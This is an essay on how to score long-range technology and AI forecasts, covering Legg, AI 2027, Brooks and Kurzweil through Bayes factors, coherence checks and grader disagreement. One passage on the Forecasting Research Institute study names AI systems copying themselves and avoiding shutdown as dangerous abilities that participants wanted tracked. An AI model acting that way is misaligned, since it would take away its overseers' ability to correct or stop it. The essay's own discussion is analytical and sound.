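An outsider's correct call means more if well-informed rivals gave it low odds at the time and had good reason to look at the question. Denrell gives the opposite example of people who judged that Elvis or the Beatles would not succeed. They were wrong but probably sensible on the evidence they had, and someone who had predicted that either would outsell every other artist would have been right without any grounds. He treats the American election forecaster Nate Silver differently. Silver's 2012 forecasts agreed with many others but were more precise, and they got all 50 states right.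 But many of those states were never in doubt, and the close ones tend to move together, so the results amount to far fewer than 50 independent ones.

A stated mechanism gives an assessor more to check than whether the prediction came true. If Sohn's jeans maker was a sign of national inflation, other manufacturers should also have been short of stock, which an assessor could have checked. Days before Lehman fell, the Marxist economist Richard Wolff told the reporter in WBAA's story that the bursting of the housing bubble would cause a far deeper crisis than anyone understood. The crisis did come through housing, so Wolff deserves more credit than if he had predicted only a crash. An assessor would still want to know how many earlier crises he had predicted.

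Later hits may be weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because one success can make the next easier. Denrell and colleagues give an example in which good and poor performers are equally common at first, and a first success raises the probability that a performer is good from 50% to 60%. Success also brings resources that help good and poor performers alike, so good ones then succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 59.5%. A second success therefore raises the probability only to 64%. For someone who fails first and then succeeds with few resources, it is 62.5%, almost as high. Technology forecasters who are also founders or investors fit this pattern well. After one famous hit, they can raise money to build the next thing they predict, so its arrival is partly evidence of their fundraising.

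## What can be scored before the target date arrives?

An assessor can sometimes score a forecast before it proves right or wrong. Some forecasters publish a date distribution, which spreads probability over the years in which an event might happen. While the event has not happened, the score is the total probability the forecaster assigned to later years. Each year without the event lowers the score by the probability assigned to that year.

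Suppose that Cora and Dev both made forecasts about a new technology at the end of 2006, and that each thought it equally likely to arrive in any coming year if it had not arrived already. Cora's median was 20 years, so she gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Dev's median was 60 years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability left after t quiet years is

probability left = 0.5^(t / median)

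Cora's forecast gave a 50% chance that the technology would not arrive within 20 years, and Dev's gave 0.5^(20/60), or 79%. If it has not arrived by then, the Bayes factor is 0.79/0.50 = 1.6 in Dev's favour. That is very little evidence, and it could not have been much more, because even someone who had said that the technology would never arrive would lead Cora by only 2 to 1.

If the technology arrives in year 21, each forecaster's score becomes the probability they gave to that year. Cora's yearly chance was 3.4% and Dev's was 1.1%, so Cora gave year 21 a probability of 0.50 × 3.4% = 1.7% and Dev gave it 0.79 × 1.1% = 0.9%. The total evidence now favours Cora by about 1.9 to 1, although the technology came after her median date. She comes out ahead if it arrives in any of the first 48 years, because Dev put so much of his probability on later years.

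An Open Philanthropy analysis applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence. It starts with several date distributions and shifts weight away from those that had given the technology a good chance of arriving already. Its central estimate was about an 8% chance by the end of 2036, but other plausible starting assumptions gave anything from 1% to 18%. The quiet years could not narrow that range much, for the same reason that they could not distinguish Cora from Dev.

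### Shane Legg's dates for human-level AI

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, is one of the few people to publish a probability distribution over dates for human-level AI early enough to score now. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. He assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene.

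Counting from the end of 2011, Legg's mean of 16 years and mode of 13 imply a median of about 15 years, or the end of 2026. His recent estimates treat human-level AI as still to come, so about half of the probability he assigned was on dates that have already passed. The table compares him with an imaginary rival who in 2011 gave human-level AI a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median arrival date of 2060.

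| | Probability Legg gave | Probability the rival gave | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not arrived by the end of 2026 | 50% | 81% | 1.6 for the rival |
| Arrives during 2027 | 7% | 1.1% | 6 for Legg |
| Has not arrived by the end of 2036 | 8% | 70% | 8 for the rival |

Legg is slightly behind, but the next ten years could shift the evidence strongly for or against him. He took a bigger risk than Cora because he concentrated his probability on a few years.

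Graders who reduce a distribution to one date can badly misjudge a forecast. AGIRecord's anonymously written *Shane Legg* classed his forecast as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But in a 2011 interview, Legg had given human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He therefore gave a 90% chance to what happened, and even a forecaster who was certain of it would have given it only 1.1 times the probability he did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Legg predicted that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, when all he had said was 50%. That will be a fair defence in 2029, but it will get weaker with each further year without human-level AI.

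The wording of the prediction is a bigger problem. In the 2011 interview, Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Under his proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass on all typical human tasks, and teams with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. An assessor should decide which of the two Legg was predicting in 2011 before either arrives.

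In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In November 2026 he said the chance of its arriving before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His 2011 distribution gives only about a 14% chance of arrival in 2027 if it has not arrived earlier. Most of the new estimate must therefore rest on what he has learned since 2011, or on an easier definition. If minimal AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, the 2026 forecast will have missed with 65% of its probability and the 2011 forecast with only about 14%, so an assessor should score them separately.

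### Do the forecasts fit together?

An assessor can test some forecasts for coherence before any outcomes are known. Anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2050, so an event can't be less likely by 2050 than by 2036. A combination of events also can't be more likely than any one of them. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a fusion station opening by 2040 cannot coherently give 30% to one opening by then and running at a profit.

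Legg's numbers fail the first test. In 2009 he gave a 90% probability to the period between 2018 and 2036, and in a 2011 interview he gave 10% to the years before 2018. Together, these imply 100% by 2036, yet he also gave only 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he said he hadn't changed his mind since 2009, so the most likely explanation is that he rounded his views differently on different occasions.

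The inconsistency between Legg's 2009 interval and his interview answers matters for scoring. The interval leaves 5% for the years after 2036 if the 10% outside it is split equally between the two ends. The interview answers leave about 35% if he spread the chance evenly between 2028 and 2050. If nothing arrives by the end of 2036, the rival with a median of 2060 would lead Legg's 2009 forecast by 14 to 1 but his interview forecast by only 2 to 1.

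A bookmaker could also make money from someone who held both views. Suppose this person buys a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the technology arrives by 2036, and sells one for 90 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2050. Whenever the first ticket pays out, so does the second, so the person loses at least 5 cents whatever happens.

Scenarios need more care, because a detailed story combines many events and its author never thinks the whole of it likely. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. His co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why they did not just write down the most likely event at each point. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a normal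 month is always the most likely, but the chance of at least one strange event over three years is 67%. A reader therefore can't assume the writers thought each event in the story probable, and would need their probability for each event to score it.

Passing these tests earns very little. A person who gives every technology 50% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 is coherent and knows nothing.

### How much should a forecast move?

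Forecasters can also give themselves away by how they change their minds. If someone expects to raise a probability next month, they should raise it now, so a rational forecaster's expected change is always zero. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test on this. They measure movement as the squared change in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. If a forecaster now says p and will later say q, then

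expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

Here E means the average over everything the forecaster might learn. The two lines are equal, and both use only the fact that q equals p on average. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has 0.25 of uncertainty, which falls to zero when the question resolves, so the total movement by then should average 0.25.

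Suppose a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 70% and 30%, and then the event fails to happen. The movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 that a rational forecaster starting at 50% would average. This person may be overreacting to news. But movement can't be negative, so a rational forecaster could reach 0.59 as often as 42% of the time. An assessor would need many such histories to be confident that a forecaster overreacts.

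The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event but not to a median date, which often moves later even when the forecaster is rational. Suppose Cora thinks a technology has the same chance of arriving each year. Each year it doesn't arrive, her median date moves exactly one year later. If her median was 20 years away in 2006 and the technology hasn't arrived by 2026, her median should still be 20 years away.

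When a technology repeatedly fails to arrive by the predicted date, forecasters score worse the more confident they were each time. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2016, then in 2016 gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2026, and the technology missed both dates, they had given that outcome a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. A forecaster who said 50% both times had given it 25%, which is 25 times as high.

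When a forecaster's median date moves by much more than the time that has passed, the passage of time can't fully explain the change. Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything moved from 2031 to 2035. The reasons he gave included errors in his group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to substantial errors in press coverage of the group's changing forecasts. The articles it lists include a Guardian piece headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

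Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding then came forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, as they explained in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Swings like these can come from real news or from overreaction, and an assessor can't tell which from a median alone.

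Their model's earlier probabilities are more informative. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then concluded that it was, based on estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A rational forecaster who gives something a 4% chance should later become nearly certain of it no more than about one time in 25. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model and are looking for the cause. METR's estimates leave some room for doubt. The organisation would not be surprised by a total speed-up at Anthropic of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

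### Questions that come due sooner

Long-range forecasters often predict earlier milestones too. In December 2011 Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned and not programmed in. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but in separate systems. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handles text, images, video games and robot control, came in 2022. Being about three years late is respectable for an eight-year forecast, but Legg's own company built Gato, so the result partly reflects what DeepMind chose to work on.

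In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for early questions that would help settle a long-range dispute. The project followed up the institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

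The participants looked for questions, mostly due by 2030, whose answers would change their minds most. To show how informative a good question might be, the researchers give the example of a concerned person who starts at 25%. This person thinks a certain development has a 20% chance of happening, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those two figures average 25%. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of the person's uncertainty on average.

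One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. The two groups agreed on much of what lay ahead, including about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, but differed over what would follow. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. If two people expect much the same things until 2030, what happens by then will be little help in deciding which of them to believe about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust the long-range forecasts of whichever side does better on the early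 questions.

Interim checks work better when a forecast predicts something unusual soon, as "AI 2027" did. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares the scenario's numbers with events and expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means that progress kept up with the scenario. The paper puts overall progress at about 65%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. The paper judges most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but acknowledges that at least one was easy.

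The 65% depends on how the writers averaged. A plain average over all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. The writers preferred to average by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of how fast AI is advancing. To their credit, that choice lowered their grade, but they were still grading their own work. The pace also needs a baseline, and a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supplies one. Its respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, so they were too optimistic on that test as well.

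An interim grade can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the scenario's timeline looked too fast. By October, Todd (2026) was reporting in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had expected progress to be too slow over the previous 18 months. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their scenario.

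Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", an earlier scenario that he published in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. This is a general impression of accuracy rather than a grading, and it comes from the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who worked on "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo.

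### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight to counter what he saw as hype. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Under the rules in Brooks (2020), "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means that it will happen by then, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and shades of blue if he was too optimistic.

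Most of Brooks's predictions are one-sided. Only nine of the 43 rows in his tables include a "by" date. The others mostly give an earliest date, and many of those predictions have held. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which offended some readers in 2018. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that he had done pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

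In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables, which had grown unwieldy as the remaining dates became sparse. He settled seven predictions early, with dates from 2026 to 2028. He called the electric car prediction correct, along with floors for robots that help elderly people out of bed and for robots that carry parcels indoors. Calling a floor early is reasonable, with little risk of error, when nobody has even a working demonstration. He admitted that one of the seven had been too optimistic. He had expected paying passengers to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business had paused. That left 19 predictions, none due before 2030, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". Brooks will still write a yearly update and mention each prediction when its date comes up.

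He has both loosened and tightened his definitions. In 2018 he predicted that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxi services before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant with no human driver, even a remote one. He has since agreed to count services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can give the cars instructions. This made the prediction easier to refute, but he still expects it to hold, because Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

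Elsewhere the changes help Brooks. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened but still depend on hidden human help, and he claims to have been right about these. He also predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. They are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader could mark this prediction as a miss. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

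Even the dates need checking. The earliest date he allows for the first driverless taxi service is 2022 in the table he published in 2020 and 2021 in the table from 2026. The difference is probably a copying error, but an assessor should work from an archived copy of the original.

A floor can earn a forecaster credit, but only against people who expected the event sooner. Suppose Brooks meant that electric cars had a 5% chance of reaching 30% of sales before 2027. If they don't, he gains a factor of 0.95/0.40, or 2.4, against an enthusiast who gave 60%, but only 0.95/0.90, or less than 1.1, against another sceptic who gave 10%. Many of his opponents were very confident, and he deserves real credit against forecasts like Elon Musk's in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

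The floors are also correlated, since most of them depend on the belief that new technology takes longer to deploy than its promoters say. The tables contain more than 20 floors dated 2028 or earlier. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, these floors provide about as much information as three independent predictions, even if all of them hold.

A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event hasn't happened before the stated date, however late it happens. Brooks's "no earlier than 2032" for humans first using cargo left for them on Mars will be equally correct whether that happens in 2033 or 2133. He now guesses that he was wildly optimistic about Mars, yet he expects to mark these predictions as not wrong. Scoring also can't penalise him for forecasts he didn't make. He made none about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote and 582 times by January 2026,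 and he lists that growth among the things he missed. He also left out a prediction that Bitcoin would fall to $200 because he knew nothing about pricing it, and that restraint is a good sign in a forecaster.

His five newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", but he gives no measure of what counts as pathetic. The 2018 tables contain a better version of this forecast, which says dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040. It would be wrong if they arrived too early or too late, and an assessor could score it like Cora's by assigning probabilities to the two dates.

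## Why do graders of Ray Kurzweil's predictions disagree so widely?

Graders have put the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's success rate at 94%, 86%, 42% and 7%. Unlike Brooks, who wrote his predictions so that people could grade them, Kurzweil wrote his as a description of the future. Most of the disagreement is about his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Its predictions rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, even through wars and recessions.

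### Six gradings of one man

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that his book contained 108 predictions for that year. He called 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, described the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions instead of 108. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to his best-known figure, 127 out of 147, or 86%.

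In January 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Assessing Kurzweil*, in which volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. Nine of the 18 who signed up made 531 judgements, grading statements as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They chose one of the two "true" grades 42% of the time and one of the two "false" grades 46% of the time. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, which made up almost a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia made 204 judgements and was harsher.

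Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), in which 34 graders made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. About half the judgements were a plain "false" and about 12% were a plain "true".

The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil in 2022 as part of a survey of well-known futurists. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it to support the 86% figure. Luu graded the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it. He took each entry as written, dropped those that were too vague or obscure to settle, and found that 4 of the other 59 had come true. Counting three borderline entries as hits would make it 7 of 62.

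| Grading | Statements | Graders | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | Himself | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | Himself | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 171, for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, for 1985 to 2019 | Himself | 7% | 93% |

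"Right" includes weakly true and essentially correct statements, and the remainder of each row is partly right or undecided.

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are grades for different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded 147 predictions, all about 2009. Luu graded Wikipedia's list, where more than half the entries concern 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers also thought Kurzweil did much worse for that year. Only 12% of their verdicts for 2019 were a plain "true", which is close to Luu's 7%. The gap for 2009 is harder to explain, because Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same predictions and arrived at 86% and 42%.

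### Where does one prediction end?

A passage's score can depend on how it is split into statements. Kurzweil wrote of 2009 that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and that "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One of the 2013 volunteers marked the first sentence false and the second true, then wondered why the second counted separately. The passage scores 50% if graded as two statements but zero if graded as one, because half of it is wrong. Splitting it also gives Kurzweil full credit for saying that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which most readers would have assumed anyway.

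Kurzweil also predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books, and he marked this prediction essentially correct. Wikipedia's version drops the displays and says that people use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the books but marked the entry wrong because the "and" requires all four sizes. A grader who scored each size separately would have given Kurzweil one out of four.

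Splitting a prediction into several statements can also lower the forecaster's score. In 2020 the graders agreed perfectly on only five of the 105 statements, and they marked all five false. Those five describe phone calls with three-dimensional images, fully convincing artificial touch and similar ways of meeting people remotely, so Kurzweil lost five marks for what was largely one mistake about virtual reality.

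### Three statements under two readings

**"Three-dimensional chips are commonly used."** In January 2010 Kurzweil defended this prediction by saying that many if not most chips then being made were three-dimensional. Rennie disagreed, citing a market survey's forecast that stacked chips would reach only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. By October Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices and quoted a 6% forecast himself, but he still insisted that the prediction was not false. He is right if "commonly" means common in some products, but a reader in 1999 would probably have taken it to mean chips in general, and on that reading he was wrong.

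Kurzweil predicted that "people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies" and that these computers are networked. He graded this essentially correct by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, camera, music player, headset, computer and printer, and by counting the several processors inside some of them. Even then he reached only "close to a dozen". Rennie asked how many of these devices were networked, beyond a phone and its earpiece. A strict grader would mark the prediction wrong on both the number of computers and the networking.

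A literal reading helps Kurzweil on his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eyes. He pointed out that he had said only that such displays would exist, and by 2010 some American military units were using them. But Luu, grading a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses, noted that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. The prediction was nearly true when Kurzweil made it if it meant that a few specialists would have such displays, and false if it meant that ordinary people would.

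IEEE Spectrum's article points out that Kurzweil complains about "myopic" readings of his words, yet some of his defences depend on their exact wording. He does seem to choose whichever reading favours the prediction. One reader of the 2013 study suggested that he uses words differently, calling a product "common" once people can buy it. That would explain several of his verdicts without bad faith, but it doesn't help readers who took the words in their usual sense.

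Kurzweil has a better case on his prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. A critic who counted only laptops called it false, but the full passage refers to devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, so phones should count.

### Does "2009" mean a year or a decade?

Kurzweil argues that he specified his predictions by decade, so something that arrived in 2011 or 2012 was essentially on time. The book's predictions are set ten years apart, so the most generous sensible reading of "2009" is the years closer to 2009 than to 2019, up to about 2014. Armstrong, who thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into the ten-year format, told his volunteers to accept anything true by 2011. Luu allowed no extra time.

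Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and one critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building a machine with the predicted speed, to start work in 2012. The critic measured the error in speed and Kurzweil measured it in years, and when a quantity grows exponentially, a large error in the quantity can be a small error in the date.

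Kurzweil also says that his opponents claim he is off by decades or centuries, or that the thing will never happen, but never that he is off by a few years. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. If one first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he thinks his picture of the future would still have been the better one. This is fair as a comparison between two forecasters, because someone who predicted 2029 would be closer than someone who predicted 2200.

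The defence is weaker when people use the predictions to make decisions. Kurzweil says he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and that he still uses his forecasts mainly to time his own projects. Rennie observes that anyone who had planned a product in the 1990s around automatic drivers or widespread real-time speech translation could have been in trouble. An error of a few years may be enough to bankrupt such a business.

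Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. If that were reliably true, his predictions would be very useful despite their poor scores, because anyone could add ten years to the dates. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Under either idea, his 1999 predictions for 2009 should have come true around 2019, so checking them cannot show which idea is right. His 1999 predictions for 2019 are a better test, because they should come true around 2029 if he is ten years early and around 2039 if everything takes twice as long. One reader gave the ten-year idea a 15% chance and the doubling idea 25%, leaving 60% for neither.

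Kurzweil's errors seem to vary by field. A reader who had followed his predictions for a decade thought in 2020 that those about software were much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps had recently become usable in ordinary conversation, but the carbon-nanotube chips he expected by 2019 were not close to arriving. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, so the date had moved back about 18 years in 15.

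Most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they come true. Armstrong points out that Kurzweil's score should therefore rise over time as long as technology keeps advancing. A higher score in 2029 would be weak evidence for the ten-year theory, because almost any optimist's score would have risen too.

### How graders' verdicts become a percentage

In 2020 Armstrong measured his graders' disagreement as the standard deviation of the answers to each statement, with "true" scored as 1 and "false" as 5. Total agreement gives 0, an even spread over the five answers gives 1.4, and an even split between "true" and "false" gives 2. The average was 0.97, about two-thirds of the way from agreement to an even spread, although some of that disagreement was only between "false" and "weakly false".

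The most divisive statement, at 1.7, was that computation would be so widespread that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. The graders may have disagreed about what counts as "rarely", or about which students Kurzweil meant. They also split, at 1.6, over whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks, even though the wording seems precise and Armstrong thought the statement was plainly false.

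Luu thinks the 12% figure for "true" is meaningless because Armstrong pooled the verdicts on all the statements, even though graders could skip some. Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105, or about 3%, came out closest to "true".

The objection is stronger for the 2013 study, where most volunteers graded only a fraction of the list. In 2020, 24 of the 34 graders completed the list, and leaving out the four who skipped around in it made no noticeable difference. The 12% figure is roughly the chance that a random grader would call a random statement true. Luu is right that this is not the share of predictions that came true, but it is still worth knowing. His own method also has a flaw, because disagreement among graders pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. If 24 people call a statement true and 10 call it weakly false, the average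 is 1.9, or "weakly true". Under the same method, only 32 statements, or 30%, come out as plainly false, compared with about half of the individual verdicts, so anyone who quotes the 3% should also quote the 30%.

Adding more graders makes the panel's average more stable but doesn't remove a bias they all share. Luu distrusts any panel drawn mostly from one online community. Kurzweil thinks some of his critics don't know what technology already exists, and he may sometimes be right. He says no translating telephone was on sale in June 2009, but one for Spanish and English had appeared by October. A volunteer who had never heard of it could have marked the prediction about translating telephones false for the wrong reason, though calling them "commonly used" would still have been an exaggeration.

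### What is missing without probabilities or a baseline

Kurzweil wrote his predictions in the present tense and attached no probabilities to them. His hit rate therefore cannot show whether he was overconfident, a problem Muehlhauser also met when he tried to grade old forecasts. Kurzweil may have been almost certain about lighter laptops and doubtful about computers in earrings, which would have shown good judgement, but graders cannot give him credit for it now. A probability distribution over dates, like Legg's, would also have settled the argument about years and decades.

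A hit rate also needs a baseline. The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own forecasts, most of them for the following twelve months. Of 59 forecasts, it counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% if partial hits count as half. The report rejects a coin toss as the baseline because most of the forecasts were about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. A 53% hit rate is excellent if informed outsiders would have given those events a 20% chance, but poor if they would have given them 60%.

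Armstrong's volunteers were told to ignore difficulty, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as a full success. The statement they rated most accurate for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but Kurzweil is not famous for predictions like that. Luu found that the correct predictions on his list were mostly safe ones, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse. Another correct prediction concerned the use of cochlear implants, which had simply kept growing at a steady rate. Boldness would excuse a low score, as some admirers say it does, only if some of the bold predictions were correct.

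Even Kurzweil's most admired prediction is less surprising compared with technology already in use. In 1990 he wrote that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. About 2 million people had internet access that year, and 124 million had it by 2000. But Rennie notes that by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals, many of them free from the government, to look up phone numbers and exchange messages with strangers. Kurzweil deserves credit for believing that such networks would spread, though the idea was not new.

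Readers of the 2013 study suggested ways to build a baseline. One remembered that, as a schoolboy, he had marked the predictions he agreed with in his copy of Kurzweil's book. Another proposed a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic whose forecasts are precise enough to grade. McMoneagle expected the average computer in 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too low. The schoolboy's notes would be more useful, because they cover Kurzweil's own predictions and he wrote them before anyone knew the outcomes.

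### Hindsight in human and machine graders

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. It can lower a grade by making a correct prediction look obvious, or raise one by making a vague prediction look as if it must have meant what happened. In a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong warned his volunteers about this with the invented prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall". It seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001, but beforehand it could have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of a Tolkien novel. He told the volunteers to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

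*situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay on the future of AI, uses a similar rule. It interprets ambiguous claims as a careful reader in 2024 would have, and the essay's only "wrong" verdict depends partly on that rule. Such rules help, but the grader still has to imagine not knowing what happened.

Language models have made grading cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) collected the 930 articles that reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News in December 2015, along with their comments. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking to describe what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and grade each commenter. The run cost about $58 and took about an hour. He then used the grades to rank the most far-sighted commenters that month.

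Karpathy preferred the model's analysis of a trial thread to his own, but he did not compare its grades with other people's. He told the model to use the "benefit of hindsight", and most of the comments were not dated forecasts. The model therefore had to decide what each comment had predicted when it already knew the outcome, which is when hindsight bias distorts judgment most. A month of comments is also a short record for ranking anyone.

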